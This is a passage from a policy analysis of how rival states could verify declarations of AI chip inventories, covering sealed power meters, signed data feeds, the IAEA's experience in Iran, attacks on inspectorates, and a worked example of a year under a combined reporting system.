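Joint computation could also match transfers. An exporter would enter the serial numbers it had shipped, the importer would enter those it had received, and both would see only the unmatched numbers. A rival could also enter its secret list of suspected data centers and learn how many were missing from the other side's declaration, without revealing the list. That would avoid the main drawback of asking about sites one at a time, though a rival could still work out whether a particular site was declared by repeating the computation with slightly different lists. Each side should have to use data it had already committed to, because otherwise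 it could invent a list that suited it.

### The mutually verified data center

Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, propose that the two sides build and guard a data center together, preferably in a neutral country. Nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. A state would send in its secret data, and the facility would check them against commitments the state had made earlier. An agreed program would then test the data and release only the result. Either side might have the right to erase or destroy the facility's memory if it feared a break-in.

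The proposal is mainly meant for checking what AI developers have computed, which requires a lot of hardware. Checking an inventory would require far less. At 100 bytes per chip, a registry of 20 million chips would take up 2 gigabytes, so a few computers in a guarded room could match transfers, add up totals and compare the declaration with a list of suspected sites. Baker and colleagues also describe small clusters, secured by both sides, that can take in a lot of information but release very little.

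Ordinary software in such a room would be easier to write and change than cryptographic proofs. But the room would hold the complete inventories of both states, so a single breach could expose them. Harack and colleagues think construction could start at once, though they acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Confidential computing, which seals off a program inside a chip, might one day replace the guarded room, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

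### Valid proofs of false data

These methods only cover data that somebody has entered. If a state leaves a hall of 10,000 chips out of its registry, the flag can stay at "below", every opened entry can match its commitment, and the proof that the total is under the limit will still be mathematically valid.

Perry argues that the American and Russian militaries need accurate warhead databases for their own purposes. False records would raise the risk of losing a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistencies. The argument partly applies to chips, since companies use their asset records for repairs, insurance and tax. But a government could hide a data hall without falsifying those records, by keeping the hall in a separate, accurate database and never connecting it to the declaration.

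Only a physical check can link the sealed data to the chips, and such a check normally reveals where the chips are. For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest putting small data centers in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container and fit it with tamper sensors. Its owner would then move it to a secret location and keep it in contact with the inspectorate, which could count the chips without knowing where they were.

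However, the sensors might reveal the container's location. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out the container's position from when the sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce this risk. A container with a broken chip would also have to return for inspection after the repair, or run without that chip. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

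## Security and trust when rival states share a data feed

Even a feed that reports very little needs equipment at the data center, such as a meter, a camera or a tamper sensor. The state with the data center (the host) and the government or inspectorate that receives the data (the recipient) have opposite reasons to distrust that equipment.

### What each side fears

The host fears that the equipment will collect more than the parties agreed. A box installed as a power meter might also contain a microphone or a radio. Even equipment that collects only the agreed data could help an attacker choose targets, because it confirms where the chips are and whether they are running. If the equipment connects to the site's network, someone could also use it to send commands into the site and damage the machines.

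The recipient fears false data. An operator could alter the sensor, change the readings on their way out, or record a quiet week and replay it while the site is busy.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, got into the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges run in ways that damaged them. Meanwhile, it replayed normal readings to the plant's operators.

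### Certification and authentication

Arms-control specialists divide the work of checking equipment between the two sides. The host *certifies* the equipment by checking that it reveals only what was agreed and cannot harm the site. The recipient *authenticates* it by checking that it measures accurately and that nobody has altered it. These tasks conflict because each side wants to examine the equipment in private, but neither trusts equipment that the other has had alone.

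Random selection largely solves the problem of letting the host inspect the equipment without giving it a chance to tamper with the meters that will be used. Suppose a site needs 20 power meters. The inspectorate brings 40 of a design that both sides have approved, and the host picks 20 at random to take away and dismantle. The inspectors keep the other 20 in sight or under seal until both sides install them together. The host never has private access to a meter that will go into use, and the inspectorate cannot influence which meters the host takes apart.

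If four of the 40 meters contained a hidden radio, the host would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one. If only one did, the chance would be 50%. A spy might accept those odds, but could not choose which hall would get the altered meter. If the host built the meters instead, the inspectors would take the random sample home.

Dismantling a meter is useful only if engineers can understand what they find. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype for measuring nuclear warheads that used a 1970s processor, because it was simple enough to examine and nobody had a reason to sabotage it for warhead inspections when it was made. An AI chip has billions of transistors, so engineers could not determine whether it has a hidden function by taking it apart. This favours separate, simple instruments over readings from the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues want states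 to build narrow-purpose verification hardware for data centers, and think that rules on what data centers compute could become verifiable within a few years if states made a serious effort. They also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would limit the secret information a compromised instrument could collect.

After the equipment is installed, seals show whether anyone has opened it, though they do not prevent this. One common type sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time if the light stops. Inspectors also need to test the sensor, because someone could feed a false current to the meter without breaking its seal. Inspectors could switch on a heater of known power and check whether the reading rises by the right amount.

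### Signing readings and blocking commands

The meter signs each reading inside its sealed case, using a private key. The signature covers the power, the time and a sequence number. The sequence numbers repeat if the operator replays Tuesday's readings on Wednesday, and a number is missing if the operator blocks a reading.

When the meter signs a message without encrypting it, the host can read the message before it leaves the site but cannot change it without invalidating the signature. If the meter also encrypted its messages, the host would have to take their contents on trust. It is therefore best for the meter to sign each message, the host to read it, and a separate device to encrypt it so that outsiders cannot read it in transit. The host's check might take an hour, but that delay does not matter for a chip count.

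Signatures can carry hidden messages. Many signature schemes use a random number that the device chooses, so one reading can have a huge number of valid signatures. Someone could program a meter to keep signing the same reading until the signature ended in ten particular binary digits, which would take about 1,000 attempts. From those digits, the recipient could learn which of 1,024 halls the meter was in. The American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described such channels in the 1980s, after working on treaty verification. A host can close this channel by requiring a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

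A one-way link stops outside commands from reaching the meter. It is an optical fibre with a light source at the site's end and only a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. But the recipient cannot ask the meter to resend lost data, so the meter has to send everything several times, and inspectors have to visit the site to update the meter's software. A one-way link also rules out any check that begins with a fresh random number from the recipient, including hardware attestation and ping-based location checks. An agreement could use one-way links for meters and leave hardware attestation to inspectors during visits.

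### How the IAEA collects data from a distance

The IAEA has collected data remotely from unattended equipment for decades. *Ahaus field test remote data transmission phase II* (1998) describes a trial that aimed to replace some routine inspections with cameras, electronic seals and radiation monitors. The trial's most important requirement was that authentic data reach IAEA headquarters without loss. The data also had to be encrypted for confidentiality.

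Current systems work similarly. According to the IAEA, unattended detectors measure neutrons and gamma rays, other sensors measure temperature and flow, and the systems send encrypted data around the clock. Software selects camera images that show movement, and inspectors compare them with the activities the plant reported. The connection can be an ordinary broadband line, provided it is separate from the plant's network and has the IAEA's encryption hardware attached.

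Smartt writes in *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* that remote transmission has grown rapidly because it saves inspectors time and money. Among the obstacles to further growth, Smartt lists data security, unreliable power and communications, and states' hesitancy. States hesitate even though the data goes to an international body that nearly all of them belong to. A direct feed from Beijing to Washington would be much harder to accept.

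### Enrichment monitoring in Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. The deal, known as the JCPOA, capped enrichment at 3.67% uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) and Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kg. Before the deal took effect in January 2016, the IAEA installed an Online Enrichment Monitor at Natanz.

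The monitor sits around a pipe that carries uranium gas. A gamma-ray detector measures the amount of uranium-235, while pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of uranium. Dividing the first by the second gives the enrichment level. According to the IAEA, results from laboratory samples could take three weeks or more, mostly because of shipping, whereas the monitor worked continuously. It had a backup battery, sealed boxes joined by special tubing, and paint that would show tampering. According to the US Department of Energy, engineers originally developed the technology for an agreement between two rivals, under which the United States monitored the dilution of Russian weapons uranium.

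Under the text of the deal, EEAS's *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, instruments would send their recordings automatically to an IAEA working space at each nuclear site, but not to Vienna. The IAEA also had to take every precaution to protect Iran's commercial and industrial secrets.

The deal also included something close to a chip registry. Iran would give the IAEA an inventory of its centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows (a centrifuge's spinning cylinders and their flexible joints) and report every change. Inspectors would number and count the parts and continuously monitor the machines that made them. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, negotiations over access could take up to 24 days. That may be tolerable for uranium, which leaves traces, but far too long for chips, which a few lorries could remove in a night.

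### Recordings that Iran kept, and cameras it removed

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether. The IAEA and Iran then agreed that the extra monitoring equipment would keep running but Iran would store the recordings under seal. Lincoln Daily News' *Explainer-IAEA's monitoring deal with Iran that expires on June 24* calls this a "black box-type" agreement. If Iran returned to the deal, the IAEA could open the recordings and fill in what it had missed.

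The plan depended on the only copy of the data surviving. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Replacement cameras did not go in until December, and the IAEA could not rule out production at the workshop in the meantime.

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the enrichment monitor, a flow meter at a heavy-water plant and the 27 cameras installed for the deal. *Iran Stops IAEA's Beyond Safeguards Cameras* (2022), from Iran's state news agency IRNA, describes the country's cooperation as goodwill that the IAEA had mistaken for a duty. About 40 other cameras stayed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The IAEA's director general estimated in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that a gap of up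 to three or four weeks might still be repairable, but the equipment did not return in that time.

Ordinary inspections continued for another three years under Iran's safeguards agreement, which is binding, unlike the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA could still estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium in June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. It had no such estimate for centrifuges, because only the deal had covered their production. A compute agreement that made declarations compulsory but the data feed voluntary could lose the feed in the same way.

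On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the morning of the planned visit, and the United States later joined the bombing. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

| Date | What the IAEA lost | What it could no longer establish |
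|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Access to its recordings | How many centrifuge parts Iran was making |
| June 2021 | Equipment and data at Karaj | The full history of rotor and bellows production since February |
| June 2022 | Cameras, enrichment monitor and flow meter | Whether Iran would have declared all the centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate it had made since February 2021 |
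| June 2025 | Accounting reports and access to nearly every site | The size and location of the enriched uranium stockpile |

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the third loss as permanent. Inspectors could return and count every centrifuge they found, but they would have no record to show whether those were all of them. After a long gap in monitoring, inspectors could likewise recount the chips still in the hall, but the recount would not show whether the operator had declared everything that arrived and left during the gap.

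### Iran's position since 2025

Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for reports on its uranium and centrifuges. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by June 2026 inspectors had access to only one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Elsewhere the IAEA relied on commercial satellite images and other public information. The images showed regular traffic at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

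In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant 17 months earlier. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

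Iran refused access because, as the host, it feared becoming a target. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of attack, and that information on its programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on the programme.

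The fear is reasonable even if Iran also has something to hide. The June 2025 attacks hit seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material. Most were well known, so the bombing does not show that inspection data helped the attackers. But on the first day of the attacks, Iran wrote that it would take special measures to protect its material, and the IAEA replied that Iran must declare any transfer. If Iran had moved its uranium, an honest declaration would have given the new location to the IAEA, whose members include the states that were bombing Iran.

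No seal, battery or encryption could have kept the data coming, because the host ordered the equipment removed. An agreement on compute can still avoid some of what happened. If the recordings have to stay in the host country, the recipient should immediately receive a hash of each day's recordings, so that nobody can alter them later without being detected. A neutral country could hold an encrypted copy, with each side keeping half of the key. A fire at one site would then not destroy the record, though the host could still refuse to release its half. The agreement should also state what the host owes if it withholds its half or removes the equipment, because without consequences it loses little by refusing.

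### Attacks on the inspectorates themselves

A state may trust an inspectorate's intentions but doubt its ability to keep data secret. On 13 April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack into the OPCW's network. Their hired car, parked at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, held equipment for attacking the building's wi-fi. The OPCW was then examining the nerve-agent poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain. Russia is a member of the OPCW, so an inspectorate has to defend its data against its own members.

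In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA. The group had stolen them from an old server, which the IAEA said it had shut down some time before. The breach is not known to have exposed safeguards data, but names and addresses could help an intelligence service find people to bribe or threaten.

The Dutch stopped the operation in The Hague, while the IAEA's weak point was a machine it no longer needed. An inspectorate for compute should therefore delete site-level data once it has finished with them and keep the rest on computers with no internet connection. Sending it totals or threshold flags instead of full inventories would also leave less to steal. SIX and the IAEA's portal encrypt declarations in transit, but inspectors must decrypt them to work on them, and an intruder inside the inspectorate's network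 could read them then.

### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

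Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. The next day, a commentary in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded convincing proof that the chips were secure. On 10 August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called Nvidia's H20 chip unsafe, outdated and inefficient. Bloomberg then reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In 2026, Beijing also objected to the Chip Security Act.

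The regulator is not known to have published any technical evidence, and Beijing had another motive, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But Nvidia could not have proved its denial either, because testing can reveal a backdoor in a chip this complex but cannot rule one out.

The dispute matters for compute declarations because a monitored state may see a verification tool as a weapon. A chip that reports its location helps the United States enforce its export rules, but the same report would also reveal the chip's location to the US military. A kill switch could enforce a treaty or cripple a rival's economy. Nvidia's recent decision to make overseas neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence is unlikely to reassure the Chinese regulator.

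### A feed that depends on one state's keys

In hardware attestation, the validity of every chip's certificate depends on the manufacturer's root key. Whoever controls that key can create certificates for chips that do not exist. An American court or intelligence agency might compel Nvidia to do so, and a Chinese agency could do the same to Huawei.

If the United States agreed to keep 50,000 Nvidia chips idle in a declared hall, China might rely on hardware attestation to confirm that they were there. But with Nvidia's help, the American government could move the chips elsewhere and leave ordinary computers in the hall to send passing reports under forged identities. A passing report would therefore show China only that it was signed with credentials certified by Nvidia's root key. Washington could trust such reports more, because it is unlikely to suspect Nvidia of forging evidence to help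 Beijing.

Physical inspection can reduce how much the two states must rely on trust. At the first count, inspectors could have each chip sign a random number and record the chip's public key in a list that both states hold. Later reports would have to match the list, so new forged identities would be useless. However, the manufacturer might have kept copies of the private keys, and the list would not show whether the chips' firmware was harmless.

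The feed would be better protected if each state supplied a power meter for the same cable and the recipient accepted a reading only when both meters agreed. Neither state would have to trust a key that the other controlled, and to report false power, a cheat would have to defeat the seals and keys of both meters or interfere with the cable itself. Two meters would cost more than one and cause more false alarms, since a disagreement might only mean that one meter needed recalibrating.

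Some researchers from the United States and China already work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) considers how researchers could develop verification mechanisms that both countries trust. It describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

### Secrets that outlast their encryption

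A declaration may need to stay secret for longer than its encryption remains secure. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

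For stored declarations, the danger is that someone has already copied them. An intelligence agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it can break the encryption, and by then it is too late to switch to a better method. If data must stay secret for s years and replacing the old encryption takes m years, the old encryption has to survive for

s + m years.

With ten years of secrecy and three years to replace the equipment, that is 13 years.

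Some entries in a compute declaration stay sensitive longer than others. If a country's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a five-year-old total is only about 1% of the current one and is of little use. A data center's location stays sensitive for as long as the building stands. States could reserve the strongest protection for locations and, for the most sensitive sites, have diplomats carry the encryption keys by hand. The declaration would then need only a symmetric cipher, in which both sides use the same key, without the public-key methods that computers use to agree on keys over a network.

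If the signature scheme were broken, an operator could forge readings from a sealed meter without touching it. Old signatures would also become weaker evidence. A state accused in 2032 of having signed a false declaration in 2027 could answer that anyone might have forged it since. To prevent this, the parties could deposit a hash of each declaration with several other governments on the day it arrives, so that a forger in 2032 could not add a document to the 2027 records.

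The commitments described earlier, which let a recipient add up sealed chip counts, depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. If someone solved it, the counts would stay secret, but the state that made a commitment could open it to show any number it liked. The recipient would then lose its protection against a false total.

It also matters which rival learns about a weakness first. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government before the public. If a treaty feed had used one of the affected algorithms, Washington would have known about the flaw while Beijing still relied on the algorithm. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring two signatures on every reading, with each state choosing one of the algorithms, so that a forger would have to break both.

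Rival states could also agree to warn each other of flaws in the cryptography that protects the feed. A state that finds a complete break of the signature scheme can easily prove it without revealing the method, by forging a signature on a message the other side chooses. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that subtler attacks are much harder to check. A machine-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

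Switching to newer algorithms reduces the danger but does not remove it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quotes a cryptographer who considers this a good time for AI to become skilled at such attacks, because the move to post-quantum methods is still under way and the schemes that survive will deserve more confidence.

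Unlike a website, which can change its software quickly, a meter behind a one-way link cannot receive updates over that link, and any new software would need fresh certification and authentication. The signing part should therefore be a separate module that both sides can replace during an inspection, with tested spares already under joint seal at the site.

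## Whether automated reporting can replace signed declarations

If feeds from registries, chips and power meters told the recipient everything it needed to know, a treaty could drop the periodic declaration. The argument for replacing it runs as follows:

1. A feed is fresher than a declaration.
2. Each report costs less.
3. Machines do not make clerical errors.
4. A state has less room to choose what it reports.
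5. The recipient therefore gains nothing from a signed declaration that it could not get sooner and more cheaply from a feed.

The conclusion could be false even if the first four statements are all true, because they concern only the delivery of data about known sites, and a declaration has other uses. Some of the statements are also better supported than others.

### Testing the premises

Automated feeds are clearly more current than signed declarations. When a stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a week-old figure omits about 2% of it and a year-old figure omits 60%. But the advantage shrinks once data arrive faster than governments can act on them. Baker and colleagues point out that saving a few hours matters little if requests for clarification and political deliberation take days.

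Automated reporting is cheap per report but expensive in total. EPA estimates that monitoring a power plant unit with a full set of instruments costs about $111,000 a year, and that preparing its four quarterly reports costs another $10,000. Each report therefore costs $2,500 to prepare, and the total comes to about $14 per hour of data. An operator that kept the instruments but stopped preparing reports would save only 8%. The proposed American survey of data centers would take each operator about nine hours a year, which would cost less than any set of sealed meters.

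Baker and colleagues think checking precisely how chips are used might require a sensor for every chip, or millions of sensors. One sensor per rack might be enough if the recipient accepted larger errors. They also estimate that verification that is ten times as fast typically costs about ten times as much. Automation makes it cheap to send data more often, but someone still has to investigate the discrepancies.

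An automated feed removes the need to retype data, which prevents mistakes such as the wrong batch names that stop the IAEA's software from matching records. But a badly calibrated meter repeats its error in every reading, whereas an official who types 92,000 instead of 29,000 makes one return wrong, and the next return will probably reveal the mistake.

An annual declaration describes a single date that the state knows in advance, so an operator could move chips out of a hall in December and bring them back in January. A continuous feed would probably show the temporary drop in chips. However, the state still influences which buildings have instruments, and leaving out a building hides far more than adjusting a figure.

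### What a feed leaves out

Even perfect feeds from a hundred buildings show only what is in those buildings, not that there are no others. A signed declaration doesn't prove this either, but by signing it the state asserts that it has listed all its sites. If an inspector later finds another site, the discovery shows that the declaration was false but doesn't contradict any reading in the feeds.

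More accurate feeds do not solve this problem, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the whole system as only as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 99% chance of detecting a violation at a declared site and a 20% chance of finding a hidden site. The state will hide a site, and the chance of catching it will be 20% even if detection at declared sites improves to 99.9%.

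Instruments also cannot measure plans, which declarations can cover. A power meter, for example, could detect a training run only after it had begun. States tell the IAEA about their nuclear plans for the next ten years and give the OPCW 180 days' notice of certain new facilities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a similar idea for AI. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check that notice before granting access to the chips.

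Somebody must also declare what the instruments are attached to. A reading of 1.9 megawatts from meter 14 is useless until the recipient knows that meter 14 covers a third of hall 5 and that no other cable supplies that part of the hall. Baker and colleagues warn about hidden power cables and backup generators without meters. They suggest that inspectors could also check a data center's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. The list of sites, the wiring plan and the list of meters are all declarations, so even a fully automated system depends on declarations that must be amended whenever a site changes.

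Negotiators could drop the feed from some agreements. Baker and colleagues argue that to verify a limit on how much compute a state owns, the recipient needs only declarations of ownership and a way to check that there are no large undeclared clusters. Feeds would keep the figures current between declarations, but the limit applies to the total that the state declares.

### Who answers for a wrong reading

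A state has to answer for a false signed declaration, but it can blame a faulty sensor for a wrong reading. The strength of that excuse depends on the general law of state responsibility and on what the treaty adds to it.

The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules of state responsibility in articles published in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely treat them as a reliable statement of customary law. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. According to *State Responsibility*, a textbook chapter, these rules apply to obligations of any sort, but a treaty's own "tailor-made" system generally prevails if the two conflict.

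The articles have no separate category for machines. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is an act of the state. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) applies this to armed forces that fight with the help of AI and concludes that their conduct is still attributable to the state. By the same reasoning, a national authority that sent a false chip count abroad would still be responsible even if its software had compiled the figure.

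A company's conduct is usually not attributable to the state, but the state may be responsible for failing to supervise the company. SIPRI (2022), in a study of autonomous weapons, describes state responsibility as covering any act or omission that breaches an obligation. *Attribution of Omissions* (2023), which concerns cyberspace, classes a state's failure to exercise due diligence as an omission. Extending these arguments to compute feeds is an inference, but it suggests that the state's position depends on who produces the reading:

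| Source of the reading | What the state answers for if the reading is wrong |
|---|---|
| The national authority's own software | The false report |
| A company's instrument that reports directly to the inspectorate | Its own failure to make the company report accurately, if the agreement requires it to |
| The inspectorate's sealed meter | Interference with the meter, or failure to prevent it |

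The sealed meter in the last row belongs to the inspectorate and gives the best evidence, but the state has made no statement about the reading. If the hall later turns out to have held twice as many chips as the meter indicated, the state can say it never declared the lower number.

A state can be responsible for an error it did not intend, unless the obligation itself requires intent, so a software bug is not automatically a defence. The state could plead force majeure under Article 23, which covers an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it materially impossible to comply. An earthquake that destroyed the meters might qualify. The plea fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had assumed the risk of it. Negotiators could therefore rule out most excuses based on faulty sensors by having each state accept, in one sentence of the treaty, the risk of faults in its reporting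 equipment.

A treaty could also make refusal to cooperate itself a breach, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that the recipient would not have to prove what a site had been doing while it was not reporting. They also propose judging governments partly by whether they report violations by companies. A host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its territory before a foreign inspectorate does, so its failure to report one may indicate that it was involved.

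### Signing once, and searching from outside

A supporter of replacement could answer that the state should sign once for the whole feed. The declaration might read: "Every reading from the listed meters is our statement, the list of sites is complete, and we will add any new site before it opens." This would make the state responsible for the readings. It would also create a continuing duty to report new sites, which the state would breach by leaving one out.

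A one-time signature gives officials no regular occasion to check what ministries and companies hold. If the declaration must be signed every year, the national authority has to ask them each time before signing, much as nuclear authorities search for research they don't know about.

A yearly signature also records what the state claimed on a known date. If a minister signed in January 2031 that there were no other sites, and a hall had been running since 2029, the statement was false on the day of signing. If the state had made only the 2027 promise, it could say that the authority was still processing the paperwork. The claim that the list is complete therefore needs renewing, although one signature can cover the readings for as long as the equipment stays the same. American power plants still certify even their automatic emissions data every quarter.

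Outside detection could find some of the sites that the feed leaves out. Baker and colleagues propose checking the owners and locations of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and also using whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These methods benefit from the number of people who work on large AI projects. The model papers listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and the lists probably left out the people who built and maintained the data centers.

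A government could still confine a secret project to a small, carefully vetted group, and the project may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the methods that rely on staff are.

Outside detection also works better with a declaration. In the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would meet employees in private and could ask them to check their employer's declarations against what they know. An electrician who had wired a hall missing from the declaration could report the omission. The feed's list of sites could serve the same purpose only if the state vouched that it was complete, which would make the list a signed declaration.

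### What researchers propose

Baker and colleagues place declarations before every form of monitoring. Organisations with thousands of AI chips would confidentially declare both what they own and how they use it, and inspectors would then check whether the declarations were correct and complete. The checking could use six "layers":

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
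- external sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer, once fully developed, should be able to verify compliance without the others, so a state would have to defeat all six. The scheme does not require a chip registry, which is one possible format for declaring ownership, but listing individual chips makes checking easier.

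The UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose brief gives the views of independent scientists rather than the UN, agrees that self-reporting cannot replace external verification. But it expects advanced on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and install widely, so it would start with other techniques, such as self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails. On this view, declarations would come first because they are available now, and would be automated later.

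The two works differ more on continuous reporting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting existing data centers with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips. These devices would confirm their readings remotely and show that nobody had interrupted them. Baker and colleagues note that remote transmission could raise security problems, and suggest that inspectors could read the sensors' logs on site under the owner's supervision. Their sensors would record continuously but might not transmit a feed. A suspicious host would find on-site reading easier to accept, but the recipient would learn of a problem only at the next visit.

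Shih and colleagues, whose group includes American and Chinese researchers, discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also examine how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. For an inventory, such a claim might be that a state has no AI chips outside its listed sites. A government has to make that claim before a meter reading can help test it.

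These researchers are all cautious about whether the technology is ready. Experts consulted for the UN brief disagreed about verification hardware that would work between states. The most optimistic estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought this was impossible. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for them. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on declarations and inspectors.

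The agreement between these works is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because Baker, Scher and Harack all took part in the expert discussion that informed the UN brief.

### One year under a combined system

A hypothetical data center has 1,000 racks of 36 chips each. Each rack draws about 49 kilowatts at full load, as at Meta's site, and about 15 when idle.

In January the state signs a baseline declaration. It lists 36,000 chips by serial number, the meters, the wiring plan and 100 racks that the state intends to add in March. Inspectors trace the cables and find a backup generator that supplies one hall with unmetered power, so they and the operator install another meter.

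In March the supplier registers a shipment of 100 racks. The site scans the delivery before seeing the supplier's list, and registers 99. The registry flags the difference, and the supplier discovers that it sent the missing rack to another customer. The site now has 1,099 racks. Two days later the meters show the load rising in the new hall, as the inspectorate expected from the state's plan.

The feed stops on 6 June. The inspectorate calls, and the operator explains that builders have cut the cable carrying the readings. For three days, a named manager reports manually every four hours that no chips have moved. The connection returns on 9 June, and the meters send their stored readings, with no sequence numbers missing.

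The stored readings do not match the manual reports. At 2 a.m. on 8 June, the load on one switchboard fell by about 245 kilowatts and stayed down, while the load on neighbouring switchboards did not change. The drop could reflect the loss of five busy racks or of 16 or 17 idle ones, but the registry shows no racks leaving.

The inspectorate asks for an explanation, the mildest of the responses Baker and colleagues list for ambiguous evidence. The others are a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips and partial penalties. The operator says it switched off some racks for maintenance. Inspectors arrive the next morning at a few hours' notice, count the racks in that hall and find five missing. The operator had sent them to another of its sites to meet a customer's urgent request. The operator registers the move, the national authority fines it for the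 false manual reports, and the state sends the inspectorate a signed correction.

During the year the operator also returns four broken racks to the manufacturer and registers them as scrapped. At the end of December the book stock is therefore

1,000 + 99 − 5 − 4 = 1,090 racks.

The annual count comes to 1,091. The extra rack came second-hand from a company that closed before registering the sale, so the operator registers it now.

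Meanwhile, the national authority writes to every ministry to prepare for the state's yearly signature. A defence laboratory that had never heard of the agreement replies that it has been running 20 racks since the summer. The feeds from all the listed sites had worked, but the national total was still 720 chips too low. In January the state signs a reconciliation that lists 39,276 chips at the original site, adds the laboratory, confirms that there are no other sites and sets out next year's plans.

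| Error | What caught it | Why the meters were not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without a meter | Inspectors who compared the cables with the wiring plan | Its power bypassed them |
| Rack missing from the delivery | Matching in the registry | One rack is about 0.1% of the site's load |
| Five racks moved without registration | A short-notice visit, prompted by the stored readings | They could not distinguish removed racks from switched-off ones |
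| Unregistered second-hand rack | The annual count | One rack is about 0.1% of the site's load |
| Laboratory with 20 racks | The authority's enquiries before signing | The laboratory had none |

A more careful operator could have replaced the five racks with electric heaters so that the load never fell. The annual count, nearly seven months later, would then have been the first step sure to expose the loss. If the defence ministry had hidden its laboratory on purpose, none of these steps would likely have found it. A whistleblower or a foreign intelligence agency might have, and the state would then have had to explain why it had signed a declaration that there were no other sites.
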